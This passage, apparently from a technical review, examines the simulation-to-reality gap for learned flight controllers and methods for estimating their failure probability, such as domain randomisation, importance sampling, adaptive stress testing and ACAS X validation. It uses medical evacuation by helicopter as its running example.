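A simulator can include the right emergency and still get the physics or sensor readings wrong. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between a controller's performance in a simulator and on the real aircraft. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute this gap to incomplete sensor models, unrealistic interactions with the surroundings and oversimplified dynamics. They tested a landing system for air taxis entirely in simulation. They used Gazebo, a robotics simulator, to calculate the aircraft's motion, but its images were too coarse, so they generated the camera views with CARLA, the driving simulator used in the J-turn tests.

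Helicopter engineers have known about most of the effects below for decades, but the measurements of how learned controllers handle them come from small drones and ground robots.

### The last few metres of a landing

A hovering rotor holds the aircraft up by pushing air down. The speed of the air through the rotor is roughly

v = √(T / (2ρA))

where T is the thrust, ρ the density of the air and A the area the blades sweep. For an eight-tonne Black Hawk, v is about 12 metres per second, and the air speeds up to about 25 below the rotor. A basic simulator works out the thrust from this average flow and does not track where the air goes next. A real rotor that descends steeply into its own wake can recirculate it and lose lift, a condition that pilots call vortex ring state. If the simulator leaves out recirculation, a fast vertical descent carries no penalty and shortens the mission, so training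 will favour it.

Near the ground, the surface obstructs the wake and the rotor gets more thrust from the same power. A common approximation for this *ground effect* is

T_near / T_far = 1 / (1 − (R/4z)²)

where R is the rotor's radius and z its height above the ground. The gain is 7 per cent at a height of one radius and 33 per cent at half a radius. The formula holds for flat, hard ground. Tall grass weakens the effect, and on a slope or beside a wall it can act more strongly on one side of the rotor than the other. A policy that trained with the formula may learn to let this cushion of air slow its descent, and will then land hard where the cushion is weaker.

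The wake also raises dust. A simple simulator draws dust as a uniform haze, but a real cloud thickens as the aircraft descends, and its drift can look like sideways movement of the aircraft. A policy trained in uniform haze could learn to steer by the texture of the ground until touchdown, and in real dust it could then correct for sideways movement that isn't happening. A small quadrotor drone showed a related weakness in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It learned in simulation to recover from a tumble and also did so in reality, but the distance it drifted differed more between the two than any other measure. This was mainly because of an unreliable optical-flow sensor, which estimates movement from changes in the camera image.

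A typical simulated lidar draws a straight line to the first surface and returns the distance with a small random error. Real pulses also come back from dust and blades of grass, and may not come back at all from still water. Random errors average out over a thousand neighbouring points, but a dust cloud shifts all thousand in the same direction. A policy trained only on random errors can therefore learn to rely on averages that are badly wrong in dust. Glare and blur degrade camera images, and vibration affects other sensors as well. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025), propeller vibration on racing drones under neural network control pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g. The team solved this by mounting the flight controller on gel pads.

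Sensors, computer, actuators and rotor each delay the aircraft's response. A total delay of τ seconds puts a correction 360fτ degrees out of step with an oscillation of frequency f. At one oscillation per second, a delay of a tenth of a second amounts to 36 degrees, which is most of the 45 degrees or so that designers often leave as a margin before the aircraft starts to swing out of control. A policy that trained without delay can learn rapid, sharp corrections. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that jerky movements may be optimal in an idealised simulator but strain the rotors of a real drone and weaken its control. Mismatched equipment can also change the timing. In early flights for *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), the controller received data 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to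 50 times a second in training.

Actuators can also stick. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025), a slider on a small aircraft stuck, and the policy's corrections were too small to free it, which left a constant position error.

Simulators often represent the patient as a weight fixed to the airframe, but a casualty on a winch cable swings with a period of 2π√(L/g), where L is the cable length. The period is 9 seconds on a 20-metre cable and 4.5 seconds once the winch shortens it to 5 metres. A policy that learned to damp the slow swing may mistime its corrections as the cable shortens and make the swing worse.

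People on the ground are probably the hardest element to simulate. Scripted figures stand still or walk along set paths, while real soldiers run towards the aircraft, crouch away from the dust, or lose their footing in a 25-metre-per-second wash while carrying a stretcher. If the simulated figures always step back when the aircraft is five metres up, a policy can learn to keep descending towards people.

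Developers also choose when a simulated mission ends. In the interception tests, each simulated engagement stopped when the aircraft reached its target. In real flight against a virtual target, the aircraft flew through the target and then manoeuvred aggressively to get it back into view. Likewise, a landing simulator that stops at touchdown does not train a policy for the minutes that follow, when the rotor is turning and people are climbing aboard.

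### Fitting and randomising the simulator

Developers usually begin by fitting the simulator to flight data, a step called *system identification*. Ferede and colleagues collected data by manually flying two racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. Their model assumes that a rotor's thrust is proportional to the square of its speed. They used linear regression to find the constant that best fits the measured rotor speeds and accelerations. The same procedure gives constants for drag and for each motor's effect on pitch, roll and yaw.

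Fitting a simulator to measured data can only adjust effects that are already in its equations. *Efficient Knowledge Transfer for Jump-Starting Control Policy Learning of Multirotors* (2026) based its simulator's motor response on tests of the real motors, but the real drone's thrust commands still showed a constant offset that did not appear in simulation. Fitting also needs data from the relevant conditions, and few test pilots will fly repeatedly into blinding dust to collect it.

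The next step is *domain randomisation*. The simulator draws new physical parameters for each training mission, so the policy has to perform well across many slightly different aircraft. Training then maximises

E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ]

where ξ is the list of parameters, J(π, ξ) the average score of policy π on an aircraft with those parameters, and E_ξ the average over the draws. The list in *AirDreamer* (2026), for a small drone, includes mass, inertia, the ratio of thrust to weight, the ratio of each rotor's thrust to its twisting force, and the speed of rotor response.

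Ferede and colleagues tested how much randomisation helps. They trained separate policies with every parameter varying by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent around its fitted value. Each policy flew the real drone three times for 12 seconds round a figure-of-eight course, and the researchers repeated each flight in the simulator from the same starting state. These are the averages for the 3-inch drone, where the score mainly rewards progress round the course:

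| Variation in training | Gates passed, real | Gates passed, simulated | Score, real | Score, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | 46 | 8.1 | 80.9 |
| 10% | 38.7 | 46 | 59.7 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 35.3 | 43 | 55.6 | 69.7 |
| 30% | 37 | 41 | 53.6 | 60.6 |

A developer relying on the simulator's scores would have chosen the policy trained without randomisation, the only one that could not fly the real course. The simulator ranked the other three correctly. Of these, the policy trained with 10 per cent randomisation had the highest real score, and the one trained with 30 per cent had the smallest gap between simulated and real scores. An evacuation service might well prefer the 30 per cent policy, which is slower but whose performance it can predict. Each policy made three short indoor flights, and a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so navigation errors had little effect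 on the results.

Randomisation prepares a policy only for the parameters and ranges that the developers chose. The fitted thrust constant was 14.3 for the small drone and 27.1 for the large one. Varying the small drone's constant by 30 per cent raises it to at most 18.6, well short of the large drone's. Policies for one drone crashed in at least 99.8 per cent of runs in a simulation of the other. A policy trained on ranges wide enough for both drones flew both in reality, though more slowly.

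Varying the simulator's parameters over wider ranges does not help when its equations have the wrong form. Suppose a simulator varies thrust by 30 per cent from mission to mission but keeps it constant within each mission. The policy never trains on thrust that rises during the last metres of a descent, even though the 7 per cent gain from ground effect at a height of one rotor radius is well within that range. It may have learned to estimate thrust in cruise and use that estimate until touchdown. Varying mass or thrust will not produce a dust cloud or a sticking actuator either. Developers have to think of each of these effects and add it to the simulator.

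### Hardware tests and retraining

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, real equipment interacts with a simulated world. For example, the aircraft's own computer might receive simulated sensor readings and send commands to real actuators on a bench. Such tests expose late messages and slow processors without risking an aircraft, but the dust and the wake are still simulated. They can also show which forms of randomisation matter. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) used them to compare drone policies trained with and without random pushes and variation in the response to commands. At the steepest angles, success fell significantly when training left out either one.

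Developers then retrain the controller with data from real flights. Retraining a whole network takes a lot of data, so some developers adjust only a small part of it. The controller in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates disturbances such as gusts from the quadrotor's recent movements and motor commands. The estimator is trained in simulation, and a small linear layer adapts it to the real aircraft. But developers can safely collect flight data only in mild conditions, and a correction that suits light wind may be wrong in a storm. Any retraining also changes the controller, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

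Designers can also give the learned part less to control. Bansal and colleagues let their landing software choose waypoints and left the motors to a mature conventional autopilot, because they thought controlling the motors directly in outdoor tests was too likely to cause a crash. In the tumbling-drone tests, a conventional inner controller that compensated for disturbances worked better than a simple proportional one, and the researchers think it made up for part of the simulator's error. This approach suits a medical helicopter better than a racing drone because it gives up some agility that a patient would not want.

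### A learned controller in real flight

In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between simulated and real flight for a demanding manoeuvre. Their quadrotor, 38 centimetres wide and 10 high, had to fly through an opening of 80 by 25 centimetres that swung like a pendulum. The policy received features from the onboard camera and motion sensors. It issued a total thrust and a rate of rotation 60 times a second, and a conventional controller carried out these commands. Training varied the delay, the thrust, the camera errors and the movement of the opening.

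| Setting | Successes | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 99.3% | 1,000 |
| More detailed simulator | 81% | 100 |
| Real flight | 80% | 10 |

The team made twelve real flights but excluded two that had no external video, although their onboard logs suggested success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate in the remaining ten is 49 to 94 per cent. If the true rate were the training simulator's 99.3 per cent, two or more failures would occur in only about one in 500 sets of ten flights, so that simulator almost certainly overestimated the success rate. The close match between the real flights and the more detailed simulator could easily be luck.

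In both failures, the drone flew too low and hit the bottom edge of the gap. That suggests an error in the simulated thrust or in how closely the drone followed its commands, though the researchers could not rule out the camera or the starting position as the cause. The drone also lost sight of the gap just before passing through, much as a helicopter can lose sight of the ground in dust. Policies trained only on stationary gaps did badly with moving ones. The camera-based version succeeded in 6.6 per cent of simulated attempts, compared with 98.9 per cent on stationary gaps.

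A controller can complete its task on a real aircraft but fly less accurately than it did in simulation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), every controller completed its sequence of target positions on a real drone, but tracking error was 35 to 60 per cent higher than in simulation on a measure that gives more weight to lasting errors. For a patient who is losing blood, how the aircraft moves on the way to the target matters as well as whether it arrives.

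### Measuring and bounding the gap

To measure the gap, engineers run the same trial in both worlds, define a number for the discrepancy, and use statistics to say how large it could be in trials they have not run. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this with small wheeled robots and a four-legged one. They sent each robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared where it went with where a simple model predicted it would go. The discrepancy in trial i is

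dᵢ = ‖ observed next state − predicted next state ‖

The bound Λ is the largest discrepancy in N trials. Their theorem gives a confidence of at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N that a new trial will stay within Λ with probability at least 1 − ε. This is because Λ can be too small only if all N trials missed the largest ε share of possible discrepancies, and the chance of that is (1 − ε)^N. With 600 trials and ε at 0.005, this chance is about 5 per cent, so the bound for the wheeled robots covers at least 99.5 per cent of new trials, with 95 per cent confidence.

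The team then added random disturbances as large as Λ to the model and searched for controllers that still worked. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one.

For the wheeled robots, Λ covers a single time step of a thirtieth of a second. If each step had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding Λ, 63 per cent of 200-step runs would exceed it at least once. The guarantee also applies only to new trials drawn in the same way as the original ones, so a bound from calm flights over an airfield gives no guarantee for a dusty clearing. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports a method that could tell environments apart by the size of their sim-to-real gap, even for walking robots on the ground.

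A single bound on the simulator's error must be as large as the error in the worst conditions. A helicopter model may be accurate at 100 metres but poor at 2 metres, and assuming the 2-metre error at every height would make the controller needlessly cautious in cruise. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the bound vary with the system's state and command. They compare two models at many sampled states, fit a curve that lies above the average discrepancies, and add a margin for the states in between. With an earlier version of the method, which ignored random variation, 44 of 1,000 simulated runs of a wheeled robot ended in a collision.

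The new method still bounds only the average discrepancy for each state and command, so a single gust can cause a discrepancy larger than the bound. It also compares a simple model with a detailed simulator and assumes that the simulator is close to reality, which is in doubt for a landing in dust.

### Correcting many simulated results with a few real ones

Developers often want to know the real success rate rather than the error at each step. Simulated trials are cheap but biased, while real ones are sound but few. *Prediction-powered inference* combines them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms. In its simplest form, the estimate is

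μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average result f of N simulated trials. The second term estimates the simulator's average error and corrects for it, using n further trials that are each run both in reality, with result Y, and in simulation under matching conditions.

Suppose a landing policy succeeds in 95 per cent of 10,000 simulated landings. The developers also make 40 real landings and recreate each one in the simulator. The policy succeeds in 32 of the real landings and 37 of the recreated ones. The correction is (32 − 37)/40, or −12.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 82.5 per cent.

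The precision of this estimate depends on whether real and simulated failures coincide. If all three simulated failures match real ones, the standard error is 5.2 points, compared with 6.3 for the 40 real landings alone. This improvement is equivalent to adding about 18 real landings. If none of the three match, the standard error is 8.1 points, and the developers would have had a more precise estimate if they had ignored the simulator. More simulated landings would not help in either case, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 pairs.

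Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with an arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials at a time and calculated intervals with a method that remains valid for small samples. Simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by more than a quarter when real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, and by more than a fifth when the correlation was 0.59. In a third experiment, the correlation was about zero and simulation did not reduce the number of real trials needed. To improve the match, the team used the same random seed for the real and simulated versions and averaged each simulated result over slightly different starting positions.

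The technique estimates an average over ordinary conditions. Forty landings will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million emergency, so engineers cannot use them to correct the simulator's errors in such emergencies. Matching a simulated landing to a real one is also harder outdoors. Engineers can record the wind during a landing and replay it in the simulator, but they cannot record an entire dust cloud.

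### Arguing that a simulator is good enough

No single measurement shows that a simulator suits its purpose, so developers must combine several kinds of evidence. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) show how to organise this evidence. They work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and at NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider. Their *digital twin*, a simulator that draws on data from the system it represents, reproduces high-altitude British airspace for training and testing AI controllers. The framework concerns air traffic control, not the flight of individual aircraft.

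It takes the form of an *assurance case*, a structured argument with evidence for each step. Such cases usually argue that a system is safe, but this one argues that the twin has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. The researchers first define each of those terms, including the airspace and the uses. The argument then has four parts:

- The stored data match the real world.
- The virtual airspace matches the stored data when it replays past flights.
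- The predicted flight paths match the replays.
- AI controllers can connect to the twin, show their plans and receive a fair assessment.

Each part relies on the one before, so the researchers can trace an error in a predicted path to the data, the replay or the prediction. Each part also has narrower claims under it, with the evidence, the assumptions and the reasons for choosing each test. One claim is that the twin reproduces the variety of real descents by Boeing 737-800s. The evidence includes the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of real and simulated airspeeds, which is about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers set no pass mark for this figure and relied partly on whether the distributions looked alike, which is reasonable for a research tool but would be weak evidence for a safety case. They do not claim to have assured the twin yet, and describe the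 framework as a map of the evidence they still need.

An evacuation simulator would need similar claims about wake, dust, delay and load, each with its own flight data, which would be much harder to get. NATS has records of more than 20 million flights, but the researchers deliberately exclude emergency, military and police aircraft from their data.

Keane and colleagues assume that they can assure the twin separately from each AI controller that uses it, though they acknowledge that the two may interact in unexpected ways. The drone-racing results give a reason to doubt this assumption for learned flight control, because the same simulator overstated one policy's score by 7 points and another's by 73. Training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors, so developers would need new paired trials for each policy.

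## Searching for failures and estimating their probability

Developers who have a usable simulator still have to decide which missions to run in it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. *Falsification*, or failure search, looks for any conditions that make the system break a safety requirement. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure with the highest probability in service. *Failure probability estimation* measures how often the system will fail overall.

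To put this in mathematical terms, let x be the full sequence of disturbances on one mission, such as the gusts, sensor errors and movements of nearby people at every time step, and let p(x) be its probability. With the controller and simulator fixed, x determines the flight. The tasks are then to find:

- any x that leads to a failure
- the x with the largest p(x) among those that lead to a failure
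- P_fail = E_p[1{x leads to a failure}]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E_p is the average over disturbances drawn with probabilities p.

An engineer repairing a controller can learn from any failure, but an authority deciding whether to allow flights needs to know the probability of failure. In all three tasks, the tester treats the controller as a *black box*, running it and observing the result without analysing its internal workings. The methods therefore suit neural networks too large to verify by mathematical proof.

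### How a failure search works

A *disturbance model* has the same role in testing as the scenario distribution has in training. In each round of a search, an algorithm picks a sequence of disturbances, the simulator applies them while the controller flies, and a program scores how close the flight came to breaking a requirement. The algorithm uses the score to pick the next sequence. If one landing clears a power line by 40 metres and another by 2 metres, a pass/fail result is the same for both, but the score directs the search towards conditions like those of the second.

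Developers often write requirements in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time, because a program can calculate a safety margin from it. One of Corso and colleagues' examples is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The margin is

ρ = min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100)

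where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet at time t. Two aircraft that pass 520 feet apart at the same height have a margin of 20 feet, and a negative margin means that they broke the rule. Margins in different units are hard to combine. If a requirement covers both rotor clearance in metres and the patient's acceleration in g, the search may pursue only one of them until someone rescales the two.

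The requirements also need a deadline, such as reaching the hospital within 30 minutes, because otherwise a controller that never takes off would pass every test.

Corso and colleagues describe several ways to choose the next sequence of disturbances. An optimiser adjusts the whole sequence as one list of numbers. This becomes difficult on long flights, because six disturbances at each of 200 time steps make a list of 1,200 numbers. A path planner grows a tree of partial flights and extends the promising branches, but it usually needs a simulator that can restart from a saved moment. Reinforcement learning trains an opponent that picks each disturbance as the flight unfolds.

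A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. The search algorithm chooses the runs, so they are not a random sample of missions, and even ten thousand runs without a failure do not establish an upper bound on the failure probability.

### The cost of random simulation

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is *Monte Carlo* simulation, which means drawing N missions at random from the disturbance model and counting the failures. If the true probability is p, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

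relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures in the batch, which is Np on average. An error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures, or 100 million missions if p is one in a million. At one second of computing per mission, a thousand processors would need about 28 hours. A mission with realistic camera images might take a minute, in which case the same processors would need ten weeks.

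Showing that a failure probability is below a limit takes fewer runs than estimating it. If three million random missions produce no failures, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below one in a million, but they will have found no faults to fix.

### How importance sampling can miss a failure

Importance sampling, which developers also use to make emergencies more frequent in training, can reduce the number of runs greatly. The tester draws disturbances from a *proposal distribution* q, under which failures are common, and weights each failure by p/q:

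P̂_fail = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1{xᵢ leads to a failure}

Suppose a landing fails when a strong crosswind coincides with a shifted load. Each occurs independently on one mission in 1,000, so the failure has a probability of one in a million. The developers run 10,000 simulated landings in which each condition occurs half the time. About 2,500 landings combine the two and fail. Each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, and the estimate is

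P̂_fail = 2,500 × 0.000004 / 10,000 = 0.000001

which is correct. The typical error is only 1.7 per cent. Random simulation would need more than three billion landings to match it.

Suppose the landing also fails when dust coincides with a lidar fault, which happens on two missions in a million. The true failure probability is then three in a million. The developers did not suspect dust or the lidar, so they left both at their real frequencies. In about 98 per cent of batches of 10,000 landings, the dust failure never occurs. In those batches, the estimate stays near one in a million, a third of the true value, and the calculated error is still 1.7 per cent.

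The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is correct on average over many batches, but this does not help a developer who has only one. About one batch in 200 contains a dust failure with ordinary wind and load. That landing has a weight of about 4 and raises the estimate to about 400 in a million. These rare, large overestimates balance the many underestimates.

According to Corso and colleagues, a poor proposal can be revealed by large weights or a small *effective sample size*, which is the number of ordinary runs that would be equally informative. Neither check would reveal the problem here, because no weight exceeds 4 and the effective sample size is reasonably large at 2,500. The developers would have found the dust failure if they had raised the frequency of all four conditions to one half. But they cannot do this for every condition they can think of, because the weights become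 unstable when many conditions are included.

### Disturbances that depend on the state of the flight

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes an experiment that produced the same error. In the simulation, a rule-based controller holds a pendulum upright while random pushes disturb it, and the pendulum can fall to either side. One method tested, the *cross-entropy method*, runs a batch of simulations, fits the proposal to the runs that failed or came closest to failing, and repeats. The version tested used a proposal that ignored the pendulum's position. It settled on pushes in one direction and so sampled falls to only one side. Over ten trials, its estimates averaged 54 per cent below the true value, with a spread of only about 5 percentage points. Because the estimates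 agreed so closely, repeating the test would have made a developer more confident in a wrong result.

Delecki and colleagues' own method makes each disturbance depend on the current state of the system. A small neural network takes the state and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution from which the program draws the next disturbance. For the pendulum, the network learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, which covers both sides. The weight of a run is a product over its time steps:

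w = Πₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at step t, d is the disturbance's probability in service, and q is its probability under the proposal. During training, the program keeps a set of runs. A new run is more likely to replace an old one if it has a higher weight or comes closer to failure. The program then refits the network to the updated set. Because near-misses can enter the set, the network can learn before it produces its first failure.

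The team compared the methods on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per trial and ten trials each. The table gives the average size of the error as a percentage of the true probability:

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random simulation | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
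| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Judging by the spread between trials and the 1/√(Np) rule, random simulation would need roughly 600,000 runs to match the state-dependent method on aircraft collision avoidance, 1.5 million on the F-16 and 14 million on the pendulum. The "true" probabilities are themselves estimates from ten million random runs and are uncertain by 4 to 7 per cent, so the comparison cannot detect errors smaller than that.

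The runs also show how the failures happen. On the F-16, the network learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre and caused more crashes. This finding gives engineers a specific weakness to work on.

### When each simulation is expensive

Fifty thousand runs may be too many for a simulator that renders camera images. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, managed with about a thousand by predicting the outcomes of most conditions instead of simulating them. Their method fits a *Gaussian process* to the results so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the outcome under untried conditions and states how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, the program simulates three new cases:

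- one where the prediction is very uncertain
- one on the predicted boundary between success and failure
- one inside the predicted failure region, chosen with a preference for conditions that are likely in service

At the end, it adds up the probabilities of all the conditions under which the model predicts failure.

The three rules compensate for one another's weaknesses. The researchers tested them on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions and a budget of 90 runs. With only the boundary rule, the program tended to concentrate on one region, and its estimate was off by 94 per cent. With all three rules, the error was under 4 per cent.

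They then tested a neural network that finds runways in camera images, using images from the flight simulator X-Plane. The network was a prototype for an autonomous cargo aircraft from Xwing, which funded the work. They varied only the approach angle and the distance to the runway, and counted a failure when the network did not detect the runway. It failed in 571 of 999 simulated images, whereas random sampling would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 0.58 per cent, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 images.

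Nobody knew the true probability, so the researchers could not measure the error of the estimate. Failures at a rate of 0.58 per cent are also not very rare, and random simulation would have reached an error of 10 per cent with about 17,000 images. The evidence of the new method's accuracy on much rarer failures comes from an artificial problem whose failure region had a similar shape. On that problem, the method came within 1 per cent of the true value in 999 runs, while random sampling produced no usable estimate in 252,500.

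Scaling the method up to an evacuation would be difficult. The program calculated the runway result on a grid of 500 by 500 points, and adding a third condition at the same resolution would raise the total from 250,000 to 125 million. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for larger problems. In 2023 they reported that their technique was supplementing the evidence for certifying the cargo aircraft with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

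They also warn that the estimate depends largely on the probabilities they assumed for the two conditions. They assumed the approach angle was normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Under that assumption, a detector that failed only above 4.5 degrees would fail on 0.13 per cent of approaches. If the standard deviation were really 0.6 degrees, it would fail on 0.62 per cent, nearly five times as many.

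### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. It uses reinforcement learning, but it trains the source of the disturbances and leaves the controller as it is. At each time step, the training program awards the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance just applied. If the flight ends without a failure, the program subtracts a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total for a failed flight is

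log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … = log p(x)

and the highest-scoring flight is the most probable failure. For example, one violent gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might crash an aircraft, and so might four moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 5. The single gust scores −9.2 and the series −6.4. The search therefore prefers the series, which has a probability of 1 in 625. An engineer who tested only extreme gusts would have looked in the wrong place.

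Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, pointed out that this method misses particularly sparse failures and tends to find ones similar to those it has already found. They proposed exploring widely in a fast, crude simulator and using a slow, detailed one to check and correct what the search learns. Their preliminary results came from a simple grid world. A crude helicopter simulator that doesn't model ground effect could not direct the search to failures that ground effect causes.

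### Collision avoidance, the fullest case in aviation

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how engineers combined these methods on a system that regulators went on to accept. Airliners carry TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close. It works by hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a large table of numbers. An optimisation program calculated the table by working backwards from possible collisions, so, as with a learned controller, no engineer wrote down what to do in each situation. (Researchers later compressed such tables into neural networks and proved some of the networks' properties.)

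To test the table, the developers needed to know how aircraft behave when they come near each other. Analysts built *encounter models* of this behavior from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They picked out the encounters, extracted variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted two *Bayesian networks*, which are probability models that represent how each variable depends on others. One network generates the starting positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the other generates each following moment from the one before. The networks preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. A simulator can then produce as many new encounters as the developers want, with statistics close to those of real traffic.

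The main safety measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The developers divide it by the same probability for aircraft without the system:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

An earlier simulation study estimated that TCAS reduces the risk of collision to about 1/8 of the risk without it when one aircraft carries it, and to 1/62 when both do and both crews follow its advice. Such a ratio is useful when data are poor. If the model makes every kind of encounter twice as frequent as it should be, the risks with and without TCAS both double and the ratio stays the same. An evacuation programme could compare a learned controller with a conventional one in the same way, using the same simulated missions for both. But the ratio still depends on the mix of situations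 and on how people behave in them. The 1/62 figure does not apply to cases like the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

Near collisions with ACAS X can be so rare that random simulation would take billions of encounters, so engineers turned to importance sampling. They also stress-tested collision avoidance systems by hand, varying climb rates, accelerations and miss distances to create the worst cases. ACAS X was one of the first uses of adaptive stress testing, which researchers have since applied to flight management software, cars and language models. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between simulation and changes to the logic.

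Even with excellent traffic data and years of simulation, the programme needed real flights to find some problems. During development, the team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to check and correct the simulation tools. A later nine-month trial in ordinary operations showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software needed further changes.

### Why evacuation may have no equivalent record

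Radar records uneventful passes as well as dangerous ones, so analysts can work out how often each kind of encounter happens. Reports of casualty evacuations are likely to be less complete. Crews have more reason to describe a flight that went wrong than one that went well, and aircraft lost over contested ground may leave no data. Pilots also turn down some of the worst missions, so the records lack conditions that a pilotless aircraft might have to fly in. Armed forces may hold better records than they publish.

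Katz and colleagues list helicopter air ambulances among the aircraft for which encounter models exist. These models cover how a helicopter moves in relation to other traffic, but not gunfire, dust or people running towards the rotor. Katz and colleagues say developers have to rely on expert knowledge for new types of aircraft without enough data. Experts can probably rank hazards sensibly, but a tenfold error in the frequency of the main hazard produces roughly a tenfold error in the estimated failure probability.

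### Scenarios from language models

Developers without a record to draw on could ask a language model to suggest emergencies, as developers of driving software already do. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) outlines a system that would do this for drones and other autonomous vehicles. A developer describes in ordinary language what to test. The model drafts a structured scenario with a goal, terrain, weather, other moving objects and sources of stress, and the developer reviews it. The model then translates the scenario into commands for a particular simulator, examines the resulting flight records, and proposes follow-up tests.

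Their example resembles medical evacuation. A drone searching for a missing person in a forested canyon loses sight of them near dense foliage, in gusting wind and with poor satellite positioning. The system would cite the relevant parts of the flight record and suggest variants with stronger gusts, a different path for the person or an earlier loss of positioning. Running these variants could show which conditions mattered.

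The system is an early design, and the paper contains no experiments. In initial interviews, practitioners suggested that automation could cut validation work by 50 to 80 per cent, but nobody has measured this. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a language model may invent an explanation, misread a scenario, give an overconfident diagnosis or oversimplify a failure that had several causes. They want each explanation to cite evidence in the flight record that a developer can check, and to include alternatives where the evidence is ambiguous. They treat everything the model produces as a proposal for a developer to review. They also warn that a loop that keeps generating tests can become expensive without reaching a conclusion.

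Emergency scenarios suggested by a language model are useful for finding failures, because any failure that the simulator reproduces faithfully is worth fixing. They do not help estimate the probability of failure, because they come with no information about how often each emergency occurs. If 40 out of 100 suggested emergencies end in a crash, the 40 per cent crash rate applies only to that list and does not indicate how often real missions will fail.

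### What a failure probability refers to

Every method here estimates the probability of failure under a given disturbance model. More runs or a better proposal distribution bring the estimate closer to that probability, but they cannot correct wrong disturbance frequencies in the model. Radar data keep models of aircraft collisions close to real traffic, but developers would have to guess some of the most important frequencies for evacuation under fire.

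They can make the guesses visible by estimating the failure rate separately under each condition whose frequency they do not know:

P_fail = Σ_c P(fail | c) · P(c)

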